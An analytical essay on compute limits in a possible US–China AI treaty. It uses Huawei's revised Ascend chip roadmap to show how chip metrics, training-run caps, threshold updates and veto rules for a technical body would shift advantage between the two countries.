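In September 2025 Huawei planned to release a single Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027, Converge Digest reported. A year later the company's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced two versions instead, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than originally planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, three months earlier.

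*Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit rate is also double what Huawei's earlier plans had led people to expect. If a treaty signed in August 2026 had included a table of future chips based on the 2025 roadmap, the table would have listed each Ascend 960 at 4 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. A fleet of 100,000 960PRs would then have counted as 400 exaFLOP/s, when its real peak was 800 exaFLOP/s.

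Some revisions were downward. Epoch AI says the earlier roadmap doubled performance with each generation, which would give the Ascend 970 of 2028 about 4 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 8 at 4 bits. ServerNews now gives 3.6 at 8 bits and 14 at 4 bits. The 950s on sale are also slower than the ones Huawei announced. A table of planned chips would have overcounted some and undercounted others, so no single correction factor could have fixed it.

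### Ways to revise the metric

The Wassenaar states review their control lists every year, but members can be slow to put changes into effect. The United States did not implement the December 2021 decision on the 70 WT threshold until March 2023, partly because American law requires a report to Congress 60 days beforehand. That fifteen-month delay is longer than the nine months by which Huawei brought the 960DT forward. Updates can also be incomplete. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that when raising its main threshold for computers, it had repeatedly overlooked a related limit of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in its rules. A treaty should state each threshold once and refer to it everywhere else.

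A formula such as TPP works better than a list for new chips, because officials can apply it the day a chip appears. But it gives an advantage to whichever side first improves something the formula leaves out. A 16-bit formula would help the United States as Rubin arrives and could help China once Huawei sells the 960PR. The scheduled reviews should therefore cover the formula, and inspectors should handle individual chips.

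Replacing the formula means converting the old ceiling into the new unit. In 2006 American officials did this for several thresholds by finding a chip at the old limit and calculating its APP. An obsolete limit of 6 MTOPS, about the level of Intel's 386 processor, became 0.00001 WT. Rival states would have to negotiate which chip to use, because the choice changes the result. Converting a 16-bit ceiling of 225 exaFLOP/s to 4 bits gives 1,000 exaFLOP/s using the B200 and almost 2,000 using Rubin, and the 910C can't be used for this conversion. The parties should name the conversion chip, or an average of several, before either side knows which choice would help it.

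Chips released before anyone has tested them need an automatic provisional rating, and the choice of default matters most to the side that is catching up. The penalty rating for undeclared chips, based on the B200's throughput per square millimetre, would be too harsh because it would rate a chip like the 910C far above its real peak until the laboratories finished testing it. Huawei plans new chips in each of the next three years, so some of its best hardware would often be overcounted. A fairer default is the maker's declared peak or a rating based on its previous generation's throughput per square millimetre, whichever is higher.

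Caps on training runs have a different problem, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their draft treaty took effect, models trained at its limit of 10^24 FLOP could be much more capable than today's models of that size. The limit could fall on a schedule:

limit after *t* years = 10^24 × 2^(−*t* ÷ *h*)

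Here *h* is the number of years it takes for the operations needed for a given capability to halve. If *h* is one year, the limit drops to about 1.3 × 10^23 after three years and to 10^22 after less than seven. A falling limit would eventually ban runs that the draft's largest unmonitored clusters could finish within weeks, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research on algorithms. The parties would also have to agree on *h*, and each side's best evidence about it would be algorithms it wants to keep secret.

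A falling limit on training runs is a bad deal for the state that is behind. If the limit fell exactly as fast as algorithms improved, the most capable model anyone could legally train would stay the same. The leader would keep the stronger models it had trained before the treaty, and the follower could never legally train models to match them.

Finally, the parties can delegate changes to a technical body. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an urgent change lasts thirty days, and either the United States or China can veto an extension. The draft limits the governing council to these two countries at first because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to consent.

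Thirty days is enough to stop a sudden breach but not to correct a bad metric. At the production rates Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Nvidia makes about 485,000 chips in that time and Huawei about 123,000. If the body found that a formula undercounted Rubin, it could raise the chip's rating for a month. Washington could then veto the extension, and the formula would again undercount Rubin, with several hundred thousand more of the chips in existence. Beijing could do the same if the formula undercounted the 960PR. The veto helps whichever country gains from the outdated rule, and that will more often be the country with the newest chips.

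When the body applies an agreed formula to a new chip, the result should stand until a laboratory finds an error, and neither government should be able to veto it. Changing the formula or the ceiling should require both governments to agree, because neither is likely to give up its say over how much computing power it may own.

### Who gains as hardware improves

Even a metric that never went out of date would leave a dispute about who benefits from better chips. Suppose the treaty capped 4-bit throughput at 1,000 exaFLOP/s. The United States could meet the cap with 100,000 B200s, whose rated power is 100 MW, or with 28,600 Rubins at 66 MW. Its engineers' progress would save money and electricity but add no capacity. If the treaty instead capped rated chip power at 100 MW, the same switch would raise American throughput to about 1,520 exaFLOP/s. (In 16-bit arithmetic Rubin is less efficient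 than the B200, so the switch would save nothing.)

A cap on die area would favour the leader for longer, especially if it counted stacked layers only once. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to reach over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint in 2028, compared with 137 million for an Ascend on SMIC's next process. Nvidia's current twofold density advantage would nearly double even if neither side's measured area changed.

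American negotiators could say that a throughput cap takes away the benefit of a lead their companies paid for. Chinese negotiators could reply that a treaty meant to limit AI capability should not let one side's capability grow by half just because its chips use less power. I think the Chinese argument is stronger, mainly because of the arithmetic.

The path of the ceiling matters as much as the unit. Suppose it starts at 5 million H100-equivalents and each country starts with none. At the 2026 rates, Nvidia's production would fill the American allowance in 11 weeks. Huawei's 880,000 a year would take:

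- 5.7 years to reach a fixed ceiling
- about three years to reach one that falls by a fifth each year
- forever to reach one that rises by a million each year

Reviews that regularly raised the ceiling would therefore preserve the American lead under a nominally equal limit. China would benefit most from a falling ceiling, under which the United States would have to retire almost half its chips before the two countries were level. Huawei's growing output shortens all three times, but Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.
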